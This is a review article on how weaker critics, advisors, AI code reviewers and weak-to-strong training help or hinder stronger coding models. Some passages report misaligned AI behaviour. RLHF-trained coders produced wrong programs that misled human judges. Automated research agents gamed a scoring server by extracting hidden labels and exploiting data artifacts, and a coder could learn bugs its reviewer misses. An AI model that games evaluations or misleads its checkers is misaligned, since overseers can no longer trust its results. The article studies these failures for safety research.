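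Training may also have led the critic to recommend drastic rewrites. Revisions made on its advice resembled the original program less than those made after self-criticism, and on LiveCodeBench the share of Qwen2.5-Coder's programs that timed out rose from 10.5% to 16.6%. In one of the paper's examples, the coder used a sliding window to count certain substrings. The critic correctly judged the program wrong but recommended nested loops over every possible substring, which is simpler and much slower.

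Xie and colleagues also state that a critic less capable than its coder typically makes the coder worse. They base this on an earlier comparison of three sizes of untrained Qwen2.5-Coder models, in which the critics could see test results. The table gives the relative change in the coder's CodeContests score.

| Coder | 7B critic | 14B critic | 32B critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | −33% | +22% | −11% |
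| 14B | −9% | −9% | +9% |
| 32B | 0% | +30% | +50% |

Three of these pairs have a critic smaller than its coder, and their results are −9%, 0% and +30%. These mixed results don't support the statement, and the table can't support the opposite conclusion either, because the differences may amount to only a few problems. The entries in the three rows are whole multiples of a ninth, an eleventh and a tenth, as they would be if the coders had solved 9, 11 and 10 problems unaided. In that case, the −9% is one problem lost and the +30% is three gained. If there is any pattern, the largest coder made the best use of criticism.

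An untrained weak critic has helped a stronger model in mathematics. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), criticism from a model that scored 40% on two years of the AIME contest raised a stronger model's score from 71.67% to 75%, a gain of about two problems out of 60. Choosing a better critic may matter less as coders improve. On problems from the finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest, *A-ProS* (2026) found that the choice of critic changed GPT-4's result by 22.6% and GPT-5's by only 5.9%.

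### Advice on what the coder doesn't know

A small model can help a stronger coder if it has learned something useful about the task. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small open models, called Advisor Models, to write advice for closed models whose weights they could not change. The closed model does the task with the advice, and the result determines the advisor's reward. As in CTRL, GRPO then reinforces the advice that worked. To save money, the researchers trained each advisor with a cheap model and then paired it with a more expensive one.

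Their programming experiment used issues from a single Python library, Tenacity, with 56 for training and 49 for testing. The aim was to resolve issues in fewer steps. The advisor wrote new advice every five steps and earned nothing if the issue remained unresolved. A resolved issue earned

0.5 + 0.5 × (40 − steps) / 40

so a fix in 20 steps earned 0.75 and one in 10 steps earned 0.875. Tests decided whether the issue was resolved, and no stronger model supplied examples of good advice.

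With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the coder, an untrained advisor cut the average run from 19.1 steps to 13.7, but the resolve rate fell from 61.2% to 52.6%. The trained advisor kept most of that reduction, at 14.4 steps, and restored the resolve rate to 61.2%. When the same advisor worked with the stronger Gemini 3 Pro, runs fell from 31.7 steps to 26.3, a 17% reduction, with no loss in issues resolved. The paper's abstract gives 24.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, but that matches the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

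The advisor gave less ambitious advice after training. For one issue about a `statistics` property, the untrained advisor wrote a four-part plan with an example fix. After training, it told the agent to inspect the property first and gave a single search command. This is useful to an agent that wastes steps looking around, but the advisor can give such advice without understanding the bug. The trained advice did not help the strong coder resolve more issues.

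The advisors raised success rates on tasks that depend on specialised knowledge. One trained on 75 tax calculations raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67.2% to 85.6%, though on only 25 test cases. Before training, the same kind of advisor had lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 64.8% to 52.0%. On a standard set of mathematics problems, training an advisor brought no significant gain, which Asawa and colleagues attribute to the advisor having nothing to learn that the coder didn't already know. They also let the strong models decide when to call the advisor, but the models rarely did.

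### Keeping bad advice away from the coder

A developer can also raise c by filtering the critic's advice. In Opera, the system of Mei and colleagues, a separate call to the critic model audits every proposed correction before the agent sees it. This audit checks whether the evidence supports the diagnosis and whether the correction is necessary. It can accept or reject the advice but can't rewrite it. A second audit determines when the agent has solved the problem and the advice can be removed.

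The researchers measured the effect by removing both audits. The agent was Qwen3.8-27B, and GPT-5.6 Sol was the critic.

| Benchmark | No critic | Critic without audits | Critic with audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 65.9% | 68.5% | 73.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro (100 tasks) | 75.3% | 78.3% | 79.3% |
| DeepSWE (long engineering tasks) | 32.4% | 36.9% | 41.3% |

On Terminal-Bench, two thirds of the gain depended on the audits. The critic was a stronger model, so this isn't a test of weak supervision, but the audits added no knowledge that the critic lacked. Opera also helped some agents that served as their own critics. On DeepSWE, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each gained 6.2 points, although part of that may come from the extra computation. A natural next test would be to use a critic weaker than its agent.

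Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, apply a filter during the coder's training. The coder writes eight programs for a problem, the tests mark each as a pass or a failure, and the critic gives each a score for how likely it is to pass. The usual GRPO advantage A then gets an extra term:

Ã = A + 0.5 × ρ × S

S is the critic's score for the program, measured in standard deviations from the group's average. ρ is the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the test results for that group, so an unreliable critic has less influence. If two of the eight programs pass, each failing one has an advantage of about −0.6. Suppose the critic rates one failing program a standard deviation above average and ρ is 0.6. The extra term is then +0.3, so training discourages that program only half as much. If the critic's ranking is unrelated to the test results, ρ is zero and the critic's scores don't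 affect training.

On six function and contest benchmarks, an 8B coder averaged 48.3% with this method, 44.9% with reinforcement learning from tests alone, and 46.0% with full weight on the critic regardless of the tests. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-issue subset of SWE-bench, the resolve rates were 18.3%, 14.6% and 15.8%, respectively.

These gains are useful, but they are little evidence about weak critics. The critic and coder are adapters on the same frozen model, so neither is weaker by design. The critic learned mainly from test results, after a first stage that could include critiques from a stronger model such as DeepSeek-V3. At test time, the system runs candidate programs in the sandbox and feeds back a critique if none passes. The formula also needs tests to determine how much to rely on the critic. When all eight programs fail, the tests produce no ranking to compare the critic against,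 so the critic adds nothing on these problems, from which ordinary GRPO also learns nothing.

### Choosing among finished attempts

A weak critic can avoid disrupting the coder by choosing among its finished attempts instead of intervening while it works. Vasudev and colleagues estimated the maximum gain from each approach on their document questions. Intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail would add 4 to 8 points, while always choosing the better of two finished runs would add 7 to 11.

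In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B critic using about 150,000 pieces of work that coding agents had done for real users. Real work is seldom graded, so the researchers measured code survival, the share of an agent's lines that remain in the version people finally merge. They could calculate it for only 4% of the data. To use the rest, they had OpenAI's o3 label every piece of work for up to 24 features, such as insufficient testing or a user's request to undo a change. The critic learned to predict both the labels and survival. The training data also included 4,238 attempts at benchmark tasks with test results.

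The researchers then had the critic choose among attempts at SWE-bench Verified by two much stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with choosing at random, on tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed.

| What the critic learned from | Four Sonnet attempts | Four Opus attempts | Eight attempts, four from each |
|---|---|---|---|
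| Benchmark attempts only | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |
| Real outcomes added, without o3's labels | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| Real outcomes and o3's labels | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |

The 15.9-point gain applies to 148 tasks and comes to about 4.7 points over all 500. It is also far larger than the gain for either model alone. The critic may have been partly distinguishing Opus's attempts from Sonnet's, which would help if one model did better on these tasks.

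For Opus alone, the evidence is thin. The +2.6 comes from the best of three ways of turning survival into a training target, and the other two gave −1.2 and +0.4. Without labels from o3, a much stronger model than the critic, the critic chose worse attempts than random selection would have. The small critics that Gandhi and colleagues trained also learned from a teacher model's critiques.

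## Can model-written critiques help people judge code?

The critics described so far advised a coding model or chose among its programs. A critic can also advise a person who has to decide whether a program is correct. That person is then the weak supervisor, and the critique needs to point out errors they would miss on their own.

Much of this work concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. If people overlook a bug, training can reward it.

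### Training a critic on planted bugs

Rating a critique is difficult if you don't know what is wrong with the code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) therefore paid contractors to plant bugs. A contractor added a subtle bug to Python code that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if they had caught it in a review. To keep the bugs difficult, the researchers asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

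The same contractor then compared several critiques of the altered code, rating each on whether it caught the planted bug, missed anything serious, invented a problem or complained about trivia, and on its overall quality. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and reinforcement learning trained a GPT-4 model, called CriticGPT, to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Contractors agreed with each other more when they had a known bug as a reference, and critics trained without the planted bugs did much worse.

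One of the paper's examples is a function that should open files only inside the directory `/safedir`. The function checks whether the file's path starts with `/safedir`. CriticGPT flagged that this check also accepts paths in directories with similar names. For example, `/safedir2/secrets.txt` would pass. CriticGPT also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, although the task never asked for anything else.

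### Bugs found against bugs invented

The more claims a critique makes, the more likely it is to include the real bug, and the more likely it is to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues control this balance with a search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search. Each comment in a critique begins by quoting a passage of the code. The procedure makes CriticGPT start a quotation, generates four continuations, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then makes CriticGPT start another quotation in each of those two, and so on for four rounds. This produces 4 + 3 × (2 × 4) = 28 critiques, from which it picks the one with the highest value of

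r + λ × h

where r is the reward model's score, h is the number of quoted passages, and λ is a bonus per passage that the user sets. Suppose one critique has a score of 1.0 and two passages, and another has a score of 0.4 and five passages. The shorter critique wins if λ is below 0.2, and the longer one wins if λ is above it. A higher λ finds more bugs and invents more. The researchers don't know which setting would produce the best training data for a coding model, because testing each one would require a separate round of RLHF.

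### The person, the critic and the team

The contractors who wrote critiques for comparison had a median of five years' Python experience, spent about 50 minutes on each critique, and could run the code. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did, and so did ChatGPT without special training. The paper charts the detection rates but doesn't give exact figures. It attributes the contractors' lower rates mainly to their shorter reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular libraries and to the difficulty of the bugs.

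Planted bugs may favor a critic trained on them, so the researchers also used naturally occurring bugs, which ChatGPT had made and an earlier contractor had caught. In the team condition, a contractor started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who had written them.

| Comparison on naturally occurring bugs | How often raters preferred the first |
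|---|---|
| CriticGPT or an unaided contractor | 62.8% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT or an unaided contractor | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT or ChatGPT | 62.7% |

People working with CriticGPT removed false claims from its critiques but didn't make them more comprehensive. These teams invented fewer problems than CriticGPT did alone, though more than unaided contractors did.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) says people with CriticGPT's help outperform those without it 60% of the time. That figure is the 60.4% in the table, which measures how often raters preferred the critiques written with CriticGPT's help, not how often anyone judged a program correctly. The raters also had a description of the known bug, which people labelling new code would not have. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after reading about an invented bug.

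An experiment in the paper's appendix measured people's judgement directly, and its results were mostly negative. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard contest problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic, without the search procedure, did not significantly improve their accuracy. The researchers suspect that the critic couldn't find the bugs. They needed many attempts from ChatGPT to get one correct solution to each problem, whereas the critic wrote only one critique of each program.

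The main experiments used short answers, averaging about 400 tokens, with bugs that a critic could locate in one place. The researchers never trained a coding model on the assisted judgements, so they could only assume that catching more bugs would lead to better code.

A separate experiment suggests that critiques also affect where people look. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs with planted problems. The developers worked without help, with a review by GPT-4, or with a complete list of the planted problems that the researchers presented as machine-written. When given GPT-4's review, they kept 89% of the issues in it and looked mostly at the lines it mentioned. They reported more minor problems than unaided reviewers did, but no more serious ones. Even the complete list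 saved no time, because the developers still had to check each comment against the code.

### Reviewing code at scale

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer that OpenAI later built for everyday use and trained as part of its coding model, Codex. Unlike CriticGPT, it can search the whole repository and run code. In the paper's tests, GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when given these abilities. By October 2025, the system was handling more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a repository) a day from outside OpenAI.

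The team deliberately accepted some missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a noisy reviewer. A comment is worth making when the following is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment that catches a bug saves two hours, and a false alarm wastes half an hour on top of the time spent checking it. If checking takes 15 minutes, the comment is worthwhile when it is more than 30% likely to be correct. If checking takes an hour, the threshold rises to 60%.

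It can take an hour to find out whether a model's comment on code is right. In a talk called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz describes dismissing a comment on her own code and learning only after an hour's work that it was right. Experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to grade the AI reviewer also struggled to judge comments on code they didn't maintain.

Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. For pull requests written entirely by Codex, the figure was 46%. These figures are encouraging, but a change shows only that the author thought the comment was worth acting on, and authors often had Codex make the change. Reception also varies between tools. *CRJudgeBench* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 31,073 reviews by the commercial tool CodeRabbit, which found that developers rejected 56.3% of them.

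AI reviewers have since become much better at finding bugs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built a benchmark, CRBugBench, from bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. Claude Opus 5 included the known bug among its top five comments in 71.9% of 1,000 open-source tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6, about five months older, did so in 47.7%. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change was merged, but only 64.2% of those they had missed. Scores were up to 25.5% lower on a company's private code, where a reviewer more often needs to know about the rest of the project.

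The benchmark gives credit if one comment in five is correct and doesn't penalise the other four, so the developer still has to work out which comments are correct. The others may also be valid, since models and people often find different problems. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT raised only 10% of the issues that human reviewers had raised in 179 pull requests. About 40% of its additional comments identified meaningful problems, but someone had to inspect the comments manually to find out which ones did.

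### When wrong programs become more convincing

Training a coding model on weak human judgements can make its programs harder for people to judge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they first watched how people judged programs. Because people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the researchers rewarded a 7B coding model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem. The correlation between this reward and people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

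Ten students experienced in Python then judged programs that the model had written before and after this training. They had ten minutes for each program, could run it on inputs of their choice, and didn't know which version of the model had written it. Their approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for the programs written after training, although the share of correct programs barely rose. Their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems that both versions got wrong, they approved 29.6% of the programs written before training and 47.9% of those written after.

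The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. But the wrong programs now often passed all three to five tests a student wrote. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests but failed the first test the student tried, while the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests but passed every test the student wrote.

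*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, from ICLR Blogposts, identifies serious flaws in that paper's experiments. In the original reading task, the training code cut the stories so short that the model usually lacked the information needed to answer. With full stories, a newer model and revised prompts, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the misleading behaviour disappeared in simulation. In the programming task, the training code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The new experiments did not repeat the programming training or either human study.

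The programming result is therefore in doubt, but not disproved. Wen and colleagues also trained a model with a reward for passing *all* the tests. This model wrote more correct programs, and its incorrect ones misled people much less. If that run had the same length limits, the limits can't fully explain the result, and the weak reward must have contributed. Still, the weak reward only imitated human approval, and the comparison rests on ten students. The study also didn't include a critic, so we don't know whether one would have helped. Wen and colleagues note that few tests of AI assistance have used misleading errors like these.

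### Can a model tell a bad review from a good one?

If people struggle to check critiques, another model might do it for them. CRJudgeBench tests this with 1,199 review comments on Python projects. Three Python experts checked real comments by human reviewers and found 764 technically correct and 65 incorrect. To get more incorrect comments, the researchers altered 370 of the correct ones. They reversed a statement ("these imports are used"), changed the name of a function or other piece of code, or attached the comment to the wrong place. The experts then confirmed that each altered comment was wrong.

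The judge is an agent that can search the repository before it decides. The table shows results on 359 test comments, of which 229 are correct.

| Judge | Accuracy | Correct comments accepted | Incorrect comments caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting everything | 63.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, untrained | 56.8% | 87.8% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.5% | 97.4% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.1% | 98.7% | 11.5% |
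| GLM-5.3 | 70.5% | 98.7% | 20.8% |
| Sentinel (Qwen3-Coder-30B, trained) | 76.6% | 98.7% | 37.7% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 did little better than a judge that accepts every comment. These scores are generous, because a model also got credit if it found and corrected the mistake while investigating but still accepted the comment.

Pan and colleagues trained Sentinel with GPT-5.6 Sol as the teacher. The student investigated a comment, and at key points the teacher, which had been given the right verdict, proposed the next command. The teacher then checked in a fresh session that the command was useful and did not reveal the verdict. The student trained on the commands that passed this check, without seeing the verdict. In one case, the comment was "Unused import", and the student was about to reject the comment because it couldn't find the import in the file. The teacher directed it to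 the proposed change, which adds the import.

This training increased the number of correct verdicts from 204 to 275. Of the 71 additional correct verdicts, 46 came from catching incorrect comments and 25 from accepting correct ones. The main results compare Sentinel only with other models and its untrained version, so they don't show how much the teacher's verification step added.

Sentinel still accepts most of the incorrect comments, and its lead may be smaller in practice. About 85% of the benchmark's incorrect comments are artificial, and Sentinel was trained on the same three kinds of alteration used in the test. None of the comments came from a review model, whose mistakes may differ considerably from a reversed sentence or a misplaced remark.

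### Claims that a person can check

A critique helps a weak judge only if checking the stated bug is easier than finding it. Suppose half of a critic's claims are true. If a person accepts 90% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 82%, of the accepted claims are true. But if they accept 89% of both kinds, only half of the accepted claims are true, the same share as before they checked.

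A critique that includes a failing input is easy to check if the reader knows what the code should do with that input. Someone who would not have spotted the flaw in the `/safedir` function can call it with `/safedir2/secrets.txt` and see the path pass the check, without trusting the critic or understanding its explanation. Knowing the correct behavior is easy for a forbidden directory, but in a contest problem it can be as hard as the original task, because working out the right output for a large input may require a correct solution.

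CriticGPT's critique about read-only access concerns design, so running the code on test inputs can't show whether it is right. That depends on what the code's author wants and how the code will change. People who lack the experience to notice a design problem often can't judge whether a reported one is real. Such claims are common. Tufano and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 77% of the problems reviewers identify concern how easy the code is to maintain, and 23% concern what it does. Some maintenance claims are easy to check; for example, a search can show whether an import is unused. For the rest, a judge needs another kind of help, such as a debate between models.

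Current reviewers could make more use of failing inputs. In CRBugBench, Yang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its turns and spent most of the others reading and searching. Developers could require a reviewer to include a failing input whenever it reports incorrect behaviour, and give less weight to comments without one.

A person can check a reported bug by running the program on the failing input, but they have nothing to run when the critic misses a bug. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee. At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so the reviewer could miss the same bugs as the coder, or the coder could learn to write bugs that the reviewer doesn't notice. The team checks for this by comparing how often the reviewer finds problems in Codex's code and in human code, and reports no sign of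 it so far. However, when they gave the reviewer less compute, its ability to find known bugs fell faster on Codex's code than on human code.

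## Can a stronger coder learn from a weaker model and overtake it?

A critic or reviewer helps only while it is in use. Training can have a more lasting effect because the student keeps what it has learned. A student that learns to reproduce a weak supervisor's judgements exactly will be no better than the supervisor, but in weak-to-strong generalization, the student outperforms it.

### Three models and one fraction

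In the standard experiment, from Burns and colleagues, the weak supervisor is a small model fine-tuned on correct labels, and the strong student is a much larger model trained on the supervisor's imperfect labels. A copy of the larger model trained on correct labels, called the strong ceiling, indicates how well the student could have done with perfect supervision.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) places the student between the other two:

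PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A student that imitates its supervisor perfectly scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0.

PGR also counts what the student could do before it saw any weak labels. This effect can be large, as results in *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) show. On multiple-choice questions, a supervisor with 0.6 billion weights scored 52.6%, and a student with 14 billion scored 79.4% before training on any of these answers. The student reached 86.0% after training on the supervisor's answers and 87.0% after training on correct ones. Its PGR is therefore 0.97, but it would already have been 0.78 without that training. *Trust Functions* instead measures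 improvement from the untrained student's score, which gives 0.87.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing, but the size of the gain depended on the task. On 22 language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, PGR could exceed 0.4 when the two models were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. On predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, PGR was usually about 0.1. Because this task is part of RLHF, the low score led the researchers to expect that simple RLHF would work poorly on models more capable than people.

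### Why a student might not copy the mistakes

The students' better results are surprising because training rewarded them for agreeing with every label, right or wrong. The usual explanation is that pretraining has already given the student a grasp of the task, so the labels only have to indicate which task is wanted. The supervisor's mistakes come from its crude rules of thumb, which may be harder for the student to learn. EleutherAI, an open research group, gives a Bayesian account in which the labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rules than for the truth, but the student starts with a higher prior on the truth.

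Two of Burns and colleagues' observations fit this account. Larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to copy them. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the data, as it began to learn the errors. On the language benchmarks, stopping at the best point would have added about 15 percentage points to PGR, but finding that point requires correct labels.

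The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. In many cases, a student agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. If a supervisor is right 60% of the time and the student agrees with 75% of its labels, the student must be repeating the supervisor's mistakes on at least 15% of the examples.

Theorists have reproduced the effect in much simpler settings. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* relates the student's improvement to its misfit, or how far it departs from the weak labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes how a student with the same capacity as its teacher can do better because a limited number of labels doesn't give it enough information to copy the teacher exactly. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random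 Matrix Theory*, find that the student's error in a two-layer network can scale as the square of the teacher's, so that a tenfold drop in the teacher's error brings roughly a hundredfold drop in the student's. These results show that a student doesn't have to be a language model to overtake its teacher, but they can't be used to predict how well a language model will judge code.

### Letting the student disagree

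Burns and colleagues tried to encourage useful disagreement with a confidence loss. For a yes-or-no question, it replaces the weak label with a blend:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

The weight α is usually 0.5. Suppose the supervisor gives a program a 0.3 probability of being correct and the student gives it 0.9. The student's rounded answer is 1, so the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. Ordinary training would pull the student towards 0.3 and reverse its answer. The blended target makes the student less confident but keeps its rounded answer at 1.

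With the largest student and the smallest supervisor, this confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Later tests on smaller open models were less impressive. EleutherAI used Qwen1.5-0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B, and the student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of them, but the average benefit was not statistically significant. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) used GPT-2 to supervise a 14B student. The confidence loss raised PGR from 0.46 to 0.61 on science questions but lowered it from 0.04 to −0.11 on reading comprehension. The loss strengthens the student's own predictions, so it helps only where they are more accurate than the supervisor's labels.

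Later methods therefore try to identify which answers are reliable. Lang and colleagues train a classifier to predict whether the student will answer a question correctly. If a correct answer is likely, the student trains on its own answer instead of the weak label. This raised PGR to 0.65 on the science questions and 0.15 on reading comprehension.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a small network, called a trust function, to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether its answer is right. They keep only the answers with the highest predicted chance of being right. With a 1B supervisor and a 13B student from the OLMo2 family, the student scored 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training with randomly chosen weak labels, 80.9% with the most trusted labels and 81.2% with correct labels.

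The filter made less difference in mathematics. An 8B student rose from 18.9% to 26.0% on contest problems after training on an unfiltered sample of answers from a 1.7B supervisor that scored only 4.3%. The student reached 26.6% when trained on filtered answers and 27.4% when trained on correct answers. Most of the gain must have come from the student's own ability, since the supervisor could solve so few of these problems.

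Both filters need correct labels for some related set of questions. The trust functions also became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. Neither team tested its filter on code. A trust function would suit code well, because a developer could train it on problems that have tests and apply it to problems that don't.

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) extends the idea from labels to full written answers. A weak judge compares each unreliable demonstration with an alternative the model wrote. If the judge prefers the alternative, the alternative replaces the demonstration in the training set. The model then trains again from scratch. With unreliable judges, including people working under time limits, this method did better than direct preference optimization.

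### Claude agents search for a better method

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues applied training on weak labels to code and had AI agents invent the training methods. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which is eight times as large. The models judged which of two chatbot answers people prefer, whether a maths solution is right, and whether a program is right.

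The programs were attempts at problems from TACO, a collection of programming exercises. The student trained on easy to medium problems, and part of the test used harder ones. Half of the programs at every difficulty level were correct, so a model could not score well just by assuming solutions to hard problems are wrong.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat task, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the task in parallel for five days, or 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.97.

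That score is probably inflated. The agents never received the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked, so they could choose methods by their test-set results. In an extreme case, an agent trained models from many random starting points, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation.

Several of the methods use the student's existing knowledge to sort the weak labels. One, with a PGR of 0.75, ranks a label higher if the untrained student's internal representation of the example predicts it and if similar examples carry the same label. The student then trains on the top half. Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, adds a search that rewards the student for giving the same verdict when the two chatbot answers swap places, a check that needs no labels.

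The researchers then applied two of the agents' methods to maths and code. They could tune the settings but not change the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about twice the result of the best human-tuned method. The second scored 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the student's untrained predictions, which were much poorer for code than for maths. If the student can't already tell good programs from bad ones, its predictions are a poor guide to which labels are wrong.

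A PGR of 0.47 is encouraging for such a small supervisor, but it measures how well the student judges programs, and neither model wrote any. A better judge might help a coder by choosing among its attempts or by rewarding the good ones, but the experiment did not test either use. Better judgment may not improve the coder, since the critics that accurately predicted an agent's failures still lowered its success rate.

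### Ways around the weak teacher

The researchers ran the main search on the chat task because the agents found ways to solve the other two without help from the supervisor. On the coding task, the agents wrote unit tests, ran the programs and read off the answers. This would be sensible in ordinary work, but it spoils the experiment because the coding task stands in for work that nobody can check by running it.

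The agents also exploited how the researchers had collected the programs. The programs came from several language models, so that no single model's style would give away the answers. The agents grouped the programs by the model that seemed to have written them, then worked out which groups contained more correct ones. If one model is right 70% of the time and another 30%, an agent can score 70% without finding any bugs, by calling everything from the first correct and everything from the second incorrect.

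Tests on harder maths and code problems did not expose shortcuts of this kind. Methods that exploited patterns in the data scored well on these problems too, presumably because the same patterns appeared there.

Some agents extracted correct labels from the scoring server. They changed their prediction for one example at a time and checked whether PGR rose or fell, which revealed the answer. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about. A limit on submissions would have stopped such tricks only if it were very low, about ten over hundreds of hours.

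Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries, though none of the researchers had predicted them. In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a monitor had to approve each agent's code before training, and a separate evaluator kept the held-out data.

### Half a point in production

Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. Anthropic describes it in its summary as the most effective method, but according to the technical account it had scored 0.78 on the chat task, well below the best. The trial used preferences between chatbot answers, not code. The model improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

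The method's reliance on the strong model may explain the result. It asks the untrained strong model which answer is better and estimates how often the supervisor errs on examples of that kind. It then combines the two by Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model gives answer A a probability of 0.8, the supervisor prefers B, and the supervisor is right on 60% of such pairs. The probability that A is better is then

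(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73

so the method overrules the supervisor. If the strong model has no opinion and gives A a probability of 0.5, the result is 0.4 and the supervisor's label stands. In the production trial, the strong model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that they asked for its opinion badly, because they had it answer A or B immediately, without any reasoning.

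### Reusing a small model's progress

Tests can do much of what these methods aim to do, but a weak model may still be useful when tests are available. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute for a large model because the model has to write many attempts. A developer who has already trained a small model this way might want to transfer the benefit to a larger one.

Ordinary on-policy distillation works badly when the student is already stronger than the teacher, because it pulls the student towards the teacher's probabilities, including the teacher's weaknesses. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the AIME 2024 mathematics contest. A 7B student that scored 56.7% fell to about 50% when it learned from a 1.5B teacher that scored 51.3%.

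Direct On-Policy Distillation instead uses the change that reinforcement learning made in the teacher. Suppose that in the interval task, reinforcement learning raised the small model's probability for the correct `<=` from 0.2 to 0.4, and the stronger student already gives it 0.6. Ordinary distillation scores the token at ln 0.4 − ln 0.6, or −0.41, which discourages the student from using it. Direct On-Policy Distillation compares the teacher with its earlier version and scores the token at ln 0.4 − ln 0.2, or +0.69, which encourages the student to use it. A penalty stops the student from moving too far from where it started.

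With this method, the 7B student rose from 56.7% to 63.1%. A 4B student, which started more than 20 points ahead of the teacher, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. Nobody checked the students' answers during training, so correct answers influenced the students only through the teacher's earlier training. This is a much clearer case than most of a weaker model improving a stronger one, but Feng and colleagues tested only mathematics.

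In a related approach, *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) takes the difference between the next-token scores of two weak models, one better than the other, and adds it to the strong base model's scores. The student then learns from the combined scores as if they came from a teacher. Adding too little of the difference has little effect, while adding too much distorts the strong model's probabilities.

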